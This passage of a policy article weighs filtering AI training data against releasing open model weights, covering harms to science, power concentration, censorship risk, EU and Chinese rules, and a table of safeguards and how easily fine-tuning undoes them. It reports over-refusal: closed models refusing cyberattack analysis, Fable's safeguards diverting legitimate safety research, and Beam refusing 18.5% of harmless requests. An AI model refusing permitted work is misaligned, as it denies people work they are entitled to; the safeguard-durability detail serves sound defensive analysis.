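Filtering also hurts scientists and doctors, because it removes useful medical research along with the dangerous material. If a clinic in a poor country can't get vetted access to a closed model, an open model with complete medical knowledge could be its only good option.

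In computer security, the same knowledge is useful for attack and defence. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. Closed models can hinder this work. Observatorio Global's *China's Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI* mentions technology platforms that said closed American models had refused to analyse certain cyberattacks. That report is second-hand and gives little detail, but O'Brien describes a similar problem in his own safety research. When he tries to make training run faster, Fable's safeguards sometimes flag the attempt and pass the work to a weaker model.

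*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute as saying that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. If the best models are all closed, a few companies decide who may use them and for what, and a government can pressure those companies. Nobody can withdraw an open model that a user has already downloaded.

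The most serious objection to filtering is that it lets someone choose what a model will never learn. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but a filtered model asked about a missing subject may give a confident wrong answer, like the one that described bone cysts as bacteria, with no sign that somebody removed the relevant text. The people who choose may also have motives other than safety, and they could use the technique that removes virology to remove accounts of a massacre. Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, developers should reject any source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and the standard's definition of harmful text includes incitement to subvert state power.

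These arguments are strong, but most of them support publishing a model's weights, not the stronger claim that its training data should be unfiltered. A model without detailed knowledge of virology is still free to download, inspect and adapt, and no company can switch it off. It also spreads power nearly as much as an unfiltered model would.

The objections about harm to science and about who chooses what to remove do count against filtering itself, but both have partial remedies. A qualified laboratory can retrain an open model on the missing subject about as cheaply as an attacker can, so filtering mostly burdens researchers who lack the skill or the data to do this. It also protects mostly against attackers who lack them. A developer can publish its word lists and samples of what it removed so that others can object to its choices, as O'Brien and colleagues did, though few commercial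 developers do. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a company can release open weights without disclosing the training data or the model's history.

However, a developer can't recall an open model once it is released. AISI, as quoted by The Decoder, calls the growing cyber ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that filters too much can still correct the mistake by releasing a less filtered model later, which is a reason to lean towards filtering when the danger is severe and the evidence is unclear.

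The most vocal people on both sides also have money at stake. *Media Monitor* describes a dispute between Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who wants the United States to build more open models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who favours more caution. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic competes with those models. Anthropic's warning in September that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk could serve the company's own interests and still be correct.

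### What governments ask for

The second *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models have large benefits for research and business, particularly for people with few resources, but that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

European law requires developers to describe their training data but not to remove dangerous science from it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open. In the official template, companies describe what they did to remove illegal content, which doesn't include legal but potentially dangerous material such as virology papers. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further for the most powerful models. It lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure,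 and says companies should choose measures that suit how they release a model and that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code thus comes close to recommending different treatment for open and closed models, but it leaves the choice to the developer.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 address abilities instead of data. According to AsiaOne, they would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws.

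At a British parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the MP Sarah Edwards asked why models need to train on everything in the world when a public body might want one for a single task. A model used only by a tax office may not need to. Developers train on everything because they sell one model to everybody, and because broad training tends to make a model better at narrow tasks too.

Developers of open models have to weigh how long each safeguard would last against how much it would hinder people with good reasons to use the model.

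| Safeguard | After anyone can download the weights | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | Lasts until someone retrains the model on the subject; little help if the user supplies the text | Gaps in neighbouring science, which a user may not notice |
| Deleting a removable module before release | Similar to filtering in small tests | Similar, but vetted users can have the full version |
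| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | Over 20 times as much retraining to undo as filtering alone, in a small model | In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, somewhat weaker biology than with filtering alone |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | A little fine-tuning usually undoes them | Some loss of general ability, depending on the method |
| Refusal training | Easy to strip out, but still guides users who leave the model as it is | Refusals of harmless requests; Beam failed to answer 18.5% of those in its developer's test |
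| Input and output classifiers | Gone | Blocked questions and extra computing, though the developer can correct mistakes quickly |
| Vetting of users | Gone | Delay, and exclusion of people without an institution behind them |
| Worst-case fine-tuning before release | Nothing to remove, but the result dates as attackers' tools improve | A later release, or none |
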